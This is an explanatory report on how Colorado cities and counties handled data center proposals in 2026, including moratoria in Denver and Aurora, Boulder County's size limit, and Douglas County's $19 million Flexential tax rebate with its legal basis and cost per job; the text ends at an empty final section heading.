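# Data center moratoria and tax breaks in Colorado cities and counties, 2026

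## Data centers in Colorado and the local powers over them

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. In 2026 Colorado's cities, towns and counties faced a wave of proposals for new ones, and their elected officials responded in opposite ways. On Monday 10 August the city council of Aurora, a large suburb east of Denver, considered for two hours whether to impose a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on applications for new data centers. The mayor broke a tie to defeat the measure 6–5, according to Denver7's *Aurora City Council rejects six-month data center ban*. The next day the three commissioners of Douglas County, south of Denver, voted unanimously for a tax rebate on a data center that the company Flexential is building in the town of Parker. The rebate is worth an estimated $19 million over 35 years, according to KOAA's *Douglas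 County approves $19M tax rebate for Parker data center*.

On November 10, Boulder County banned all but very small data centers from the land it zones. On November 23, Aurora passed a moratorium after all. It lasts through September 2027, according to Harford (2026) in *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*.

### What a data center is and how to measure one

Data centers range from a single room in a company's office to facilities that cover millions of square feet. Wilson (2026) explains in *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development* that companies have used them for decades to keep websites online, process payments and stream video. The current wave of construction is largely due to artificial intelligence. Training and running AI models takes bigger buildings and significantly more energy and water than the older uses.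 Wilson cites a federally funded study that found data centers used 4.4% of the nation's power in 2023 and that their share could triple by 2028.

Developers build most of Colorado's data centers on speculation and lease capacity to various companies, according to Howard Geller, founder of the nonprofit Southwest Energy Efficiency Project, in Booth's *What's the status of massive data centers in Colorado* (2026), an explainer for the Colorado Sun. In colocation, one company runs the building and rents space and power in it to others, as Flexential does in Parker. A hyperscale data center is much larger, usually 100 megawatts or more, and serves one big technology company. Colorado has one, which QTS operates in Aurora.

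The megawatt (MW), the main measure used in the local debates, is a rate of electricity use equal to 1,000 kilowatts. Inside Climate News' *Wyoming County Approves Construction of What Could Become the Largest Data Center* cites a US Department of Energy estimate that one gigawatt, or 1,000 MW, can power 750,000 to one million average homes, or roughly 750 to 1,000 homes per megawatt.

While drafting its rules, Boulder County equated 75 kilowatts with the average daily energy use of 2.5 homes, and the comparison still appears in *DC-26-0003*, the county's web page for its land-use change. Kilowatts measure the rate of energy use, not the amount, so the comparison is right only if the servers run for one hour. It implies that a home uses about 30 kilowatt-hours a day, which means servers drawing 75 kilowatts around the clock would use as much energy as about 60 homes. The commissioners finally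 set the limit at 50 kilowatts, or about 40 homes by the same calculation.

Published megawatt figures also measure different things. Flexential's page *Denver*, which covers its Parker site, lists 22.5 MW of capacity for the uninterruptible power supply, the equipment that keeps the servers running during an outage. It also lists a "power usage effectiveness" of 1.3, which means the whole building draws 1.3 watts for each watt that reaches the computers. At full load, Parker would therefore draw about 29 MW from the grid. Figures for other projects may or may not include cooling, so small differences between them mean little.

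### Where Colorado stands

Colorado has 60 data centers, which ranks it 22nd among the states, and 59 of them are in the Front Range urban corridor along the eastern foot of the Rockies, according to McHugh (2026), in *Data Centers*, an article for the Colorado Municipal League. Geller described them in June as small to medium, which does not fit the QTS campus. A Denver council member put the number in Denver at about 50, and city staff in Aurora counted nine in June, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora City Council rejects data center moratorium*. With Flexential's older site in Englewood, those counts already total about 60, which would leave none for the rest of the state, so the council member may well have meant the Denver metropolitan area.

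The Parker building, with 249,000 square feet on 17 acres, is a mid-sized project by these standards. CoreSite is building a larger one in three phases in Globeville-Elyria-Swansea, a neighborhood of north Denver. Booth reports that the campus would draw 65 to 75 MW when complete, and that the first phase, finished in June, uses about 18 MW. The later phases, which would account for the rest of that power, had no permits as of the spring, according to *Colorado Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of local moratoria that runs to April.

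The company Global AI plans a data center at a former Carestream Health plant near Windsor, in Weld County, north of Denver. It could become the largest in the state, according to *Weld County commissioners approve permit for Global AI data center* (Wilson, 2026), but the power offered so far is too little for that. The first phase is to use 27.5 MW, and the local utility has said it is prepared to deliver 35 MW, about half of what CoreSite plans in Denver. Global AI's advertised goal of 1 gigawatt by 2029 is for its whole network, which includes a site in New York.

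Officials in Logan County, on the northeastern plains, discussed a possible request for a data center of nearly 2 gigawatts, close to 90 times the capacity at Parker. *Massive Data Center Slated for Northeastern Colorado* (Best, 2025) reported that the head of the local economic development corporation spoke of a potential $15 billion investment. Officials in Sterling, the county seat, talked about 4,000 acres, much of it presumably for solar farms, according to Kiowa County Press' *Growing microprocessors instead of wheat in northeast Colorado*. The project was still only a possibility, and the county had no data centers at the time.

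Projects in neighboring states show that the Logan County figure is plausible. The software company Oracle is building a 2,500 MW project in southern New Mexico, which the Colorado Sun equates with the output of that state's entire existing grid. A Wyoming county has approved a campus planned to open at 1,800 MW.

Colorado's governments disagree on what counts as a large data center. Broomfield's moratorium covers data centers of 10 MW or more. A failed state bill would have regulated those above 30 MW, Weld County's zoning code uses 50 MW, and Longmont's cap is 100 MW. Flexential's Parker building is big enough for Broomfield's moratorium but would not have been covered by the state bill, though only narrowly if cooling is counted. The building has 450 times the capacity that Boulder County now allows.

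### Who controls what

No single government in Colorado controls every aspect of a data center. Cities and towns zone the land inside their limits, and counties zone the rest, known as unincorporated land. Larimer County, just north of Boulder County, says in explaining its moratorium that county zoning does not apply inside cities and towns. Cities and towns with their own charters also have home rule, the power to govern local matters, including most land use. Denver and Broomfield are each both a city and a county, so one council in each does both jobs.

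Longmont lies mostly within Boulder County, but the county's 50-kilowatt limit doesn't apply in the city, whose own cap is 2,000 times higher.

Local officials control land use mainly through zoning ordinances, special-use permits and moratoria, according to Law Week Colorado's *Data centers in Colorado*. Some approvals reach elected officials only if someone appeals. In Colorado Springs, the planning department approved a data center called Project Taurus by administrative decision on 11 June, according to KRDO's *'Project Taurus' data center moves forward* (2026). Opponents appealed, and the city council scheduled its own final hearing for 17 September, according to KOAA's *City Council sets September 17 as final vote date for Project Taurus*.

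Cities and counties have little authority over electricity. Denver7 noted in August that Aurora has no authority over the energy effects of data centers, which are the responsibility of Xcel Energy, the state's largest utility, and the Public Utilities Commission, the state body that regulates it. Xcel applied to the commission to settle how data centers should pay for the extra costs they cause. Larimer County tells its residents that it owns no power or water utilities and does not set rates.

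Local governments can still regulate electricity indirectly by setting conditions for building. In April, Weld County (2026) adopted zoning rules that require a "will serve" letter, in which a utility agrees to supply the site. Boulder County's limit, measured in kilowatts, is also a land-use rule. At the state level, Colorado's emissions targets for the power sector apply to regulated utilities such as Xcel, and Geller warned in the Sun that they would not cover a data center with its own off-grid power plant.

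Taxing power is divided differently, because several public bodies tax the same property. Each sets its own mill levy, a property tax rate in dollars per $1,000 of assessed value. A levy of 10 mills on equipment with an assessed value of $1 million brings in $10,000 a year. Each body can give up its own share of a company's taxes but not the others' shares. In April, for example, Douglas County created a rebate for child care providers that covers 75% of "the county portion" of their property taxes.

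One building can need separate decisions from separate governments, as the data center in Parker did. The town approved it because the site falls under the town's land-use authority. The servers and generators inside are subject to the business personal property tax, Colorado's yearly local tax on business equipment, and Douglas County's commissioners agreed to pay back the county's share of that tax. Flexential will still owe the equipment tax to the town and the schools, along with the ordinary property tax on its land and building. It will buy its electricity from the utility CORE Electric.

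A "no" vote by the commissioners on 11 August would therefore have cost Flexential money but left its permission to build in place. Several residents came to the hearing to object to noise, water use and higher electric bills, but the commissioners were voting only on the tax.

### The decisions of 2026

State lawmakers could have set common rules, but two competing bills died at the end of the spring session. By August, Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* described a patchwork of moratoriums, incentives and new restrictions. Aurora adopted a moratorium only after several refusals. Its council rejected one again on 26 October (Harford, 2026, *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*). Another attempt failed in early November, while a ban on tax incentives for data centers moved ahead (Harford, 2026, *Aurora data center tax-incentive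 ban advances amid another failed push*).

| Date (2026) | Government | Decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Larimer County | Begins a 30-day moratorium, later extended to 25 February 2027 | *Colorado Moratoria*; Larimer County |
| 17 February | Logan County | Puts data center rules into effect in place of a 2025 moratorium | *Colorado Moratoria* |
| 6 April | Weld County | Allows data centers under 50 MW in industrial areas, 4–1 | Weld County; Wilson |
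| 18 May | Denver | Passes a one-year moratorium unanimously; it ends on 21 May 2027 | Wilson; Axios |
| 19 May | Jefferson County | Extends its moratorium to March 2027 | Wilson |
| 2 June | Boulder County | Begins a six-month moratorium | Boulder County |
| June | Longmont | Caps data centers at 100 MW | Wilson |
| 11 June | Colorado Springs | Planning department approves Project Taurus; opponents later appeal | KRDO; Wilson |
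| July | Broomfield | Passes an 18-month moratorium on data centers of 10 MW or more | Wilson |
| July | Lochbuie | Passes a five-year moratorium, the longest in the state | Wilson |
| 10 August | Aurora | Rejects a moratorium, 6–5; orders new standards, 7–4 | Denver7; Sentinel Colorado |
| 11 August | Douglas County | Approves the Flexential rebate unanimously | KOAA |
| 9 September | Weld County | Approves Global AI's permit, 5–0 | Wilson |
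| 26 October | Aurora | Rejects a moratorium again | Harford |
| Early November | Aurora | Advances a ban on tax incentives; another moratorium attempt fails | Harford |
| 10 November | Boulder County | Bans data centers above 50 kilowatts on unincorporated land | Boulder County |
| 23 November | Aurora | Passes a moratorium through September 2027 | Harford |

At least 18 Colorado cities and towns had passed moratoria by the latest statewide count, which the Colorado Municipal League, representing 269 municipalities, gave in Focal News' *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (30 November 2026). The league's 1 September list had named eight. Some of the increase may reflect better record-keeping, since the league asked municipalities in September to report actions it had missed. Nationally, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or ban by early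 October, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

The league's figure covers only cities and towns, including Denver and Broomfield, which are also counties. Adding Jefferson and Larimer counties, whose moratoria run into 2027, brings the total to at least 20 jurisdictions. This is a count of moratoria passed, some of which may no longer be in force. Those in Monument and Palmer Lake, for example, were for only six months.

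## Douglas County's case for the Flexential tax rebate

Douglas County first put the Flexential rebate on its consent agenda for 11 August, the list of routine items that a board passes together without discussion. Commissioner Kevin Van Winkle moved it to the regular agenda so that the board and the public could comment, KOAA reported. He and fellow commissioners George Teal and Abe Laydon voted for it.

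The rebate covers the county's full share of the equipment tax, an estimated $19 million over 35 years. It does not reduce Flexential's other property taxes. Flexential confirmed to KOAA that the data center would create 16 jobs. No news outlet appears to have reported a change to the deal between the vote and early December 2026.

The rebate fits the commissioners' wider policy toward business. In December 2025 they passed a resolution promising faster permits and fewer duplicate regulations, which they signed again in front of more than 400 guests, according to Douglas County's *Heading into 2026, Commissioners reaffirm commitment to business community* (2025). On 11 August they argued that the equipment tax is bad because companies pay it on the same property every year, and that it holds back business. They also argued that the county gives the rebate to any company that asks. Several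 of the residents who opposed the rebate agreed with them about the tax.

### How the equipment tax works

Hansen (2024), writing for the Colorado legislature's nonpartisan research staff, explains in *Business Personal Property Tax* that the tax is part of the general property tax, though business owners often talk about it as a separate one. Goods held for sale, farm equipment and most software are exempt.

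By 15 April each year, a business must send the county assessor a list of the equipment it had on 1 January, with the year it acquired each item and the original cost. The assessor then reduces the cost for age, using state tables of how long equipment lasts and how quickly it loses value. If the total is less than $56,000, the business owes nothing, according to Douglas County.

Only a percentage of the remaining value, known as the assessment rate, is taxable. The rate was 27% in 2025 and 26% in 2026, and is due to fall to 25% in 2027 and stay there. Each local body then applies its own mill levy to that taxable value. The county government's levy was 19.774 mills in 2025, up from 18.726 the year before, according to Douglas County's *Top 10 Accounts by Authority by Tax Year*.

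Flexential has an older data center in Englewood, about a mile from the Parker site, according to Data Center Map's *Flexential Denver*. Its equipment was the second most valuable locally assessed business equipment in the county in 2025, according to Douglas County's *Top 10 Taxpayers by Authority by Tax Year*.

| Step | Flexential's Englewood equipment, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Value after depreciation | $60,691,304 |
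| Assessment rate | 27% |
| Assessed value | $16,386,650 |
| County levy | 19.774 mills, or $19.774 per $1,000 |
| County tax charged | $324,030 |

A full rebate on that equipment would have returned only the $324,030 that the county charged. The school district's two levies on the same equipment totaled 45.528 mills and brought in $746,051, 2.3 times the county's charge. The county's commissioners therefore control less than a third of the equipment tax that a data center pays.

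Customers of a colocation business often bring their own servers and can be taxed on them separately. At the Englewood address, JPMorgan Chase Bank and a company called Tech Finance have their own tax accounts, with equipment worth $34 million between them. A rebate for Flexential does not automatically cover its customers' equipment. Flexential's tenants in Parker could ask the commissioners for their own rebates, which would add to the $19 million.

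### The state law behind the rebate

The commissioners' authority comes from section 30-11-123 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, *New business facilities*, under which a county may negotiate a payment or credit with a taxpayer who establishes a business facility there. The payment in any year cannot exceed the county's own tax on the facility's equipment that year, so the $19 million is a forecast. The rebate can grow if Flexential installs more equipment than the county expects, and it will shrink if the equipment loses value and the company doesn't replace it. Changes in the assessment rate or the county's levy will also affect it.

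Thirty-five years is the longest term the law allows. In August 2014, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning an Increase in the Maximum Term of a Business Incentive Agreement* (2014) raised the limit from ten years.

The law sets low requirements for a new facility. Mesa County, in western Colorado, describes them as at least $1 million of new equipment and one new full-time job, and Flexential easily meets both. Mesa County approved a rebate for a textile company that had bought just over $1.2 million of equipment and created at least one job.

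The rules are stricter for a business that is already in the county. It can get a rebate on the equipment it adds in a qualifying expansion. Without such an expansion, it must document a "substantial risk" that it will move the facility out of Colorado, give its reasons for considering a move and show that it is considering at least one other state. The commissioners must then approve the payment at a public hearing. A company with a new building does not have to show that it would have gone elsewhere without the money.

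The section also allows a county to raise its levy above the usual state limit on property tax revenue by as much as it pays out in these incentives, although other limits on taxes may still apply. If Douglas County did so, other property owners would cover Flexential's rebate. KOAA's report on the hearing includes no such plan, and without one the rebate would come out of the county's budget.

### What the rebate costs

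Over the 35-year agreement, $19 million averages about $543,000 a year. Divided among 16 jobs, the total is $1.19 million per job, or about $34,000 per job per year.

The county will pay much of that money decades from now, so the deal costs less than the headline figure. Its present value is the sum that would cover all the future payments if invested today at a given interest rate. At 4% interest, 35 level payments of $543,000 have a present value of about $10.1 million, or $633,000 per job. At 3% the present value is $11.7 million, and at 6% it is $7.9 million. The payments probably won't be level, since equipment loses value between replacements. If Flexential fills the building early and its equipment then ages, the county pays more of the money in the first years and the present value is higher.

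For the county government, $543,000 a year is a modest sum. Hansen estimated that all business equipment in Douglas County, including that of the utilities, brought the county government $13.2 million in 2023, and the Flexential rebate equals about 4% of that. The rebate is larger relative to the county's past rebates. Properties across the county received more than $8.7 million in equipment tax credits over eight years, or about $1.1 million a year, according to the Douglas County Economic Development Corporation's *Douglas County Business & Development Incentive Program* (2024). Flexential's deal would be worth about half of that yearly average, though the total may include a general exemption for small amounts of equipment as well as negotiated rebates.

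Together, the other taxing bodies would collect more than the county rebates. At the 2025 levies, equipment that qualifies for a $543,000 county rebate would also generate about $1.25 million a year in school district taxes. Parker, with a levy of roughly 2.6 mills, would collect only about $71,000.

The county's net loss, which none of these figures measures, depends on how much the rebate influenced Flexential's decision to build in Parker. The county loses the whole $543,000 a year if the company would have built there anyway, but nothing if the rebate brought the data center to Parker, because the county would otherwise have had no equipment there to tax. The cost per job is therefore an upper limit on what the county paid for each job, if the estimate holds.

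### The EdgeConneX precedent

The commissioners had considered larger data center rebates before. EdgeConneX, which has built more than 50 data centers worldwide, owned an empty one at 8451 Highfield Parkway and had signed an agreement with the county in November 2019 for a ten-year, 100% rebate. In January 2024 its representative, Todd Workman, asked the county to extend the rebate to the longest term available and to commit to similar deals for the site's future tenants.

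Workman wrote that EdgeConneX would spend about $170 million turning the shell into a working data center, but only if customers committed to it. Of the two interested customers, one expected to bring about $800 million of computers and related equipment, and the other about $200 million. Both were also looking at sites outside Colorado and comparing taxes.

In a memo dated 5 March, Douglas County (2024) estimated what full rebates would be worth.

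| Company | Equipment | Average rebate per year | Total rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business A | about $800 million | $1.8 million | $65.2 million over 35 years |
| Business B | $200 million | $465,000 | $16.3 million over 35 years |
| EdgeConneX | not listed separately | $195,676 | $6.8 million |

The two tenants together expected to create six to eight jobs. Their rebates would have totaled $81.5 million, or between $10 million and $14 million per job, roughly ten times the figure for Flexential. These were estimates, and each tenant would still have had to return to the commissioners for its own agreement. But the county's staff had already drafted a letter of support for Teal, then the board's chair, to sign. The letter offered a 100% rebate for up to 35 years and a waiver of some permit and inspection fees. The terms Flexential received in 2026 were the ones the county had been prepared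 to offer two years earlier.

KOAA did not report how much equipment the county expects in Parker, but the memo allows a rough estimate. The estimated rebate for each of the memo's two tenants was 8.15% of the cost of the equipment. If the same ratio applies to Flexential, a $19 million rebate implies about $233 million of equipment. This assumes that the county used similar tax rates and depreciation for Flexential and the two tenants.

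The tax formula can serve as a partial check. At the 2025 levy and the 25% assessment rate that starts in 2027, a yearly county tax of $543,000 requires equipment with an average depreciated value of about $110 million. That is nearly twice the value of Flexential's equipment in Englewood. It is also 47% of $233 million, a plausible average over 35 years only if the company keeps replacing its equipment, because few servers would still be worth half their purchase price after ten years.

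The inferred $233 million is more than the project's entire construction cost, which the contractor, PCL Construction, puts at $192 million, according to Connect CRE's *250K-SF Denver-Area Data Center to Open Early Next Year*. That cost covers the building and at least some of the power and cooling equipment, so the county may have counted servers that Flexential will install later, or it may have used a different ratio. Without the county's worksheet for Parker, the $110 million average is the safer number because it depends only on the tax rates.

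### The argument and the objections to it

Van Winkle said he dislikes the tax because a company that buys a piece of equipment, even a chair, pays sales tax on it and then is taxed on it "again and again and again and again" for as long as it has value. Laydon said the tax falls on things that "just don't make a whole lot of sense."

Van Winkle's description is accurate, though the taxable value falls as the equipment ages. Land and buildings are also taxed every year, so yearly taxation alone does not set equipment apart. A stronger argument is that servers are business inputs, which a company buys to produce something else. Many economists prefer to tax the final product, because a tax on inputs raises costs at each stage of production. Walczak (2025) applies this principle to sales tax in *State Taxation of Data Centers*, written for the Tax Foundation, a research group that favors tax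 policies aimed at growth. He writes that most states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, often on condition that the company meets economic development targets. Colorado has no such exemption for large data centers, so Van Winkle was right that a company there can pay both sales tax and property tax on the same server.

The residents who objected mostly accepted this. Joe Lugo of Parker, who could not attend the meeting, told KOAA beforehand that the equipment tax was a "double tax" and especially hard on small businesses. Doug Chestnut told the commissioners that he opposed the tax too, but complained that "you're charging everybody else in this county the same thing." He was suggesting that if the tax is unfair, it is unfair to everyone who pays it, and that relieving one large company does not help the others.

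Teal replied that he would vote for a full credit for any business that requests one. "I don't care how big. I don't care how small," he said. Laydon said the county's practice had always been to grant such requests.

This is a serious reply to the charge of favoritism, but state law makes the promise hard to keep. Under section 30-11-123, an established company that is neither expanding nor at risk of leaving Colorado does not appear to qualify, even if the commissioners want to include it. The county's EdgeConneX memo described eligible businesses as those "locating or expanding in Douglas County." A machine shop that has been in Castle Rock for 20 years and plans to stay there would keep paying the tax, while a new competitor could get back all of the county's share.

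County documents also describe a less automatic process than Teal did. Douglas County says on its economic development page that it offers incentives "on a case-by-case basis." The incentive program that the Economic Development Corporation proposed in 2024 was written for unincorporated areas, which would exclude Parker. Under its terms, approving one incentive would not set a precedent for the next. Although Teal could promise his own vote, he could not bind his successors.

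The commissioners could help every business, because Colorado's constitution allows local governments to reduce or eliminate their own share of the equipment tax through a general exemption or credit, as Hansen notes. Douglas County has used this power on a small scale. Since 2015 it has had an exemption of $100,000, well above the state's minimum, so the smallest businesses already owe the county nothing on their equipment. Ending the county's share for everyone would cost about $13 million a year at 2023 levels. That cost is a good reason for the commissioners to hesitate, but it is also why Chestnut's objection is strong. If the tax is bad, that is a better reason to cut it for all businesses than to give new ones a rebate.

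The case for favoring new facilities rests on investment. Laydon said the tax "impedes business." At the rates due in 2027, the county's share will cost a company about 0.5% of the current value of its equipment each year, and the school levies will add about 1.1%. These percentages are small, but the sums are very large, and companies pay attention to them. Workman told the county that an exemption would be "very important" to EdgeConneX's investment and to its customers' choice of location. He was asking for money at the time, and the building he wanted to fill had been empty despite more than four years of a full rebate for its owner. He would presumably explain that the tenants, who would own most of the equipment, had no guarantee of their own rebates.

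The project's timing weakens the county's case for the rebate. Flexential had already broken ground in Parker by October 2024 (Flexential, 2024), 22 months before the commissioners voted. When they voted, the data center was about five months from its planned opening in January 2027. Craig Cook, a Flexential senior vice president, told the real estate publication Bisnow that "demand for us is driven locally," which suggests that the company had reasons to build near Denver whatever the county did. But he also said in the same interview that other states were winning data centers with a "more business-friendly climate."

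Laydon said the county has always approved these requests, so the commissioners could argue that Flexential counted on the rebate when it chose the site and left the paperwork for later. That is possible, but neither Flexential nor the commissioners made this claim in KOAA's report, and a company sure of the rebate would have had little reason to wait so long to secure it.

"This corporation is getting 19 million for providing 16 jobs," Lugo said. He compared the rebate with a tax break for the grocery company Kroger, which he recalled as about $3 million for 250 jobs at a King Soopers store. By his figures, Kroger received about $12,000 per job and Flexential about $1.19 million.

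The rebate looks expensive per job partly because it refunds a tax on equipment, and a data center has a great deal of equipment and very few workers. The county's 2024 memo treats either job creation or capital improvements as grounds for a rebate. On that view, the investment justifies the rebate, and the 16 jobs are an added benefit. But the usual local benefit of investment in equipment is the tax on it, and the county has agreed to return its share for 35 years. That leaves the county government mainly with the tax on the land and building.

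In 2024, the county's economic development agency proposed an incentive specifically for jobs, at a much lower price. It offered $5,000 for each new job paying more than $60,000, plus another $1,000 if the job was in aerospace, healthcare, finance or clean energy. The company would have had to document the jobs and keep them for at least 24 months. At $5,000 each, 16 jobs would have earned Flexential $80,000.

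To receive a rebate the county created in April, child care providers must have a license in good standing and commit to spending the money on approved purposes, such as keeping staff or improving their facilities, according to Douglas County. KOAA reported no similar conditions on how Flexential uses its $19 million, and no requirement that it keep the 16 jobs.

Other objections at the hearing concerned the data center itself. Gail McDonnell of Castle Rock said the commissioners were giving money to "a billion-dollar corporation" whose neighbors would endure noise, heat and light. Jack Faunce, Flexential's vice president of procurement, responded on water, electricity and noise. According to Flexential's *Denver Gazette* (2026), a summary the company posted on the day of the vote, the Denver Gazette's editorial board supports the company and called Douglas County's approach an example for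 other communities. The summary cites the building's cooling system and Flexential's willingness to pay for its power infrastructure. These are reasons to allow the data center, which Parker had already done, and have little bearing on whether it needed a rebate.

Lugo also asked why the agreement had to last 35 years, far longer than the terms of the commissioners who approved it. "Why isn't it 10 years? Why isn't it five years?" he said. KOAA reported no answer from the commissioners. The simplest explanation is that 35 years is the legal maximum and the county's standard offer, as the draft letter for EdgeConneX suggests.

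Flexential will have to decide every few years whether to replace aging equipment in Parker or put the new machines somewhere else, and a long rebate that covers each replacement gives it a reason to stay. But the later payments are a poor way to attract a company, because businesses usually discount future money more heavily than governments do. If the payments are level, the county uses a 4% interest rate and the company wants a 10% return, a ten-year rebate would cost the county 43% as much as the 35-year one in present value but be worth 64% as much to the company. The county could also have signed a shorter agreement and renewed it if it was working, whereas the full term means commissioners who take office in the 2050s will still be rebating Flexential's taxes.

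## The case for a pause: Denver and the governments that followed

On 18 May 2026, Denver's city council voted unanimously for a one-year moratorium on new data centers. Several members said they regretted the one CoreSite was finishing in Elyria-Swansea, but the council couldn't stop it because CoreSite already had its permits. Douglas County's commissioners were in a similar position in Parker, where they had no say over whether Flexential could build.

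### Why supporters want to pause first

A zoning code lists the uses a city or county allows in each district. When a company proposes an unlisted use, staff have to fit it into the nearest category. According to The Gazette's *Denver stops new data centers for 12 months*, Denver council member Kevin Flynn said he thought the city had approved CoreSite's building under "storage and trade facilities," which "really doesn't speak to what this facility is."

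Other codes have the same gap. Jefferson County, west of Denver, found that its closest definition was almost 50 years old, according to Westword's *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data centers*, a reprint of a Colorado Newsline story. Loveland adopted its code in 2018, when large data centers were still not a well-defined use, according to The NoCo Herald's *Loveland’s yearlong data-center moratorium began in October, staff says* (2026). Denver officials estimated that 71% of Colorado cities have no specific rules for data centers, Denver7 reported.

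Colorado law gives officials little room to correct a bad approval made under an outdated code. Under a state law reproduced in Justia's *Applications* (2022), a local government must judge an application for a site-specific development plan by the rules in force when the developer submits it. If a city spent a year writing new rules while still taking applications, the new rules might not apply to any project filed that year. Developers who knew stricter rules were coming would also have a reason to file early.

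Phillips County, in the state's northeastern corner, gave this reason when it declared an emergency and paused applications on 27 February. The county wanted "to prevent the filing of a Permit application" until it had a reasonable chance to decide on its rules, according to its *Resolution No. 2026-02-27-01* (2026).

Supporters in Denver were also responding to inaction by the state legislature, which had let both of its data center bills die about a week before the council voted. Council member Diana Romero Campbell said she was grateful that the city was "not waiting for the state to decide what happens in Denver."

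### What a moratorium can and cannot stop

A moratorium stops staff from handling applications without changing the zoning map. Denver's bill covers applications "where a data center is the proposed primary use," according to tldrgov (2026), a site that lists the council's agenda items. A hospital or a grocery chain can therefore still add a server room. Staff may not accept, process or approve zoning permits, site development plans or amendments for data centers, as Oladimeji (2026) reports in *Denver City Council Approves a One-year Moratorium on Data Centers*. Facilities used mainly for telecommunications are exempt.

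A loose definition of "data center" can apply to ordinary businesses. Phillips County's definition covers any building "specifically designed or modified to house networked computers," with no minimum size. In Woodland Park, a small city west of Colorado Springs, council member Catharine Nakai warned against an ordinance that would keep Walmart or Safeway from having a server room.

Projects that a government has already approved usually escape a moratorium because their developers have a vested right, the legal right to finish even if the rules later change. Approval of a site-specific plan creates this right, but zoning alone does not, according to Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-68-103*. The owner of an empty industrial lot therefore can't claim a vested right just because the city allowed data centers there last year. The common law, which judges develop case by case, also protects owners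 who have taken substantial steps toward building, as Levy (1999) explains in *Changes to Colorado's Vested Property Rights Law*.

A government can override a vested right if it pays compensation. This includes fees for architects, lawyers and other consultants, with interest, but not the property's lost value, according to Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-68-105*. The bill might be modest for a project not yet under construction, but for a building close to completion, like CoreSite's, it would presumably include most of the cost of construction.

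State law lets a county pause development for six months without a public hearing while it prepares a zoning plan. Counties can also adopt longer pauses under their general land-use powers. The Colorado Supreme Court allowed a reasonable moratorium long enough to prepare a master plan in *Droste v. The Board of County Commissioners of the County of Pitkin* (2007), according to the case notes in Justia's *2021 Colorado Code* (2021).

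The courts have set no maximum length for a moratorium. The US Supreme Court has suggested that moratoria of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism," but it upheld one of 32 months, according to the Colorado Municipal League's *Legal Corner*. In 2016 the Colorado Supreme Court refused to treat a five-year moratorium in Fort Collins as a true "temporary time-out," and contrasted it with one of ten months. Lochbuie's data center moratorium also lasts five years, so a landowner who sued the town would surely cite that ruling. Lochbuie has a stronger legal position than Fort Collins did, however, because Fort Collins's moratorium conflicted with state oil and gas law, and Colorado has no comparable law on data centers.

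The league notes that a city can't suspend an ordinance with a lesser act, such as a resolution, and passing an ordinance takes time. Denver's leaders announced their plan in February, according to The Denver Gazette's *Denver plans moratorium on new data centers* (2026). A committee cleared the bill on 31 March, and it took effect on 21 May. For almost three months, a developer who had read the news could still have filed under the old rules, though none appears to have. Larimer County avoided this gap by imposing a 30-day moratorium first and holding its public hearing 13 days later.

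### CoreSite and Denver's vote

CoreSite's DE3 building is at 4900 Race Street, next to the National Western Stock Show complex. It has about 180,000 square feet and is the first purpose-built data center in Denver in more than 20 years, according to *Denver Moves to Pause New Data Center Proposals*, a post on the local blog Naked Denver. CoreSite planned two more buildings, for a campus of roughly 600,000 square feet.

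The moratorium exempts DE3 but blocks the other two, as Bhakta (2026) reported in *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*. Those two account for roughly three-quarters of the campus's planned 65 to 75 MW. A CoreSite spokesperson told Denver7 that "this moratorium is not about CoreSite," but its immediate effect is mostly on CoreSite, since news coverage of the vote names no other company whose plans it stopped.

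Nearly 60 people, many of them neighbors of the building, signed up to speak on 18 May, and the council heard more than two hours of testimony. Its president, Amanda Sandoval, apologized to the neighborhood for not stopping the project in October 2024, when CoreSite asked for a $9 million tax incentive. It isn't clear that she could have stopped it, because the zoning let CoreSite build without a council vote, and refusing the incentive would have worked only if the company needed the money.

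Some residents wanted more than a pause. Jesus Loaiza asked the council to go straight to a ban. Alessandra Chavira, a community activist, hoped the city would eventually shut DE3 down and put the building to another use. Vested rights make that unlikely.

Darrell Watson, who represents the area on the council and sponsored the moratorium, said that once Denver has new regulations, the CoreSite building "will be held accountable" under them too, according to Denver7's *Denver city leaders launch data center working group*. He is probably right about some of them. A vested right does not exempt a building from rules that apply to all property, such as building, fire and electrical codes. A zoning rule written only for data centers, such as a minimum distance from homes, would be much harder to apply to a building that is already there. Neighbors who want changes at DE3 would do better to press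 for general standards than for a data center ordinance.

### Denver's working group and its deadline

The ordinance created a working group to recommend new rules. According to the plan in GovTech's *Denver City Council Approves Data Center Moratorium*, the group has 26 members: seven residents, seven city staff members, three council members, three people from advocacy groups, two each from utilities and unions, one from the industry and one subject expert. The city is spending $400,000 from its Climate Protection Fund on the process and has hired two outside firms to run it.

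Mayor Mike Johnston described the group's task as deciding whether Denver wants data centers and, if so, how many, where and of what kind. He said residents keep raising concerns about water use, electricity costs and noise. Watson's main concern is location. He said the industrial land where Denver allows data centers lies mostly in communities of color, and he wants rules on how, where and when companies can build them.

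Denver named the members of its data center advisory group on 7 October, as Booth and Lenz (2026) reported in *Denver names data center advisory group amid moratorium*. This was ahead of the city's end-of-October target but 139 days into the 365-day moratorium. Alfonso Espino, an organizer with the Globeville Elyria-Swansea Coalition, had called the delay in forming the group "shameful" in August. He also objected to the mayor's office and council members hand-picking its members, and said the process felt like a "dog and pony show" that would end in recommendations the city could ignore.

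His last point is correct, since the group can only advise. The schedule is also a problem. The recommendations are due by May 2027 and the council expects to take up a package of policies that summer, Axios reported, but the moratorium ends on 21 May. Unless the council extends it, developers could apply while members were still debating the new rules, and the old rules would continue to govern those applications. An extension looks almost unavoidable on the current schedule. The mayor's office and the sponsors agree that the deadline should move if necessary, according to Mile High CRE's *Denver Forming Working Group Around Data Centers*.

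### Larimer, Jefferson and the other pauses

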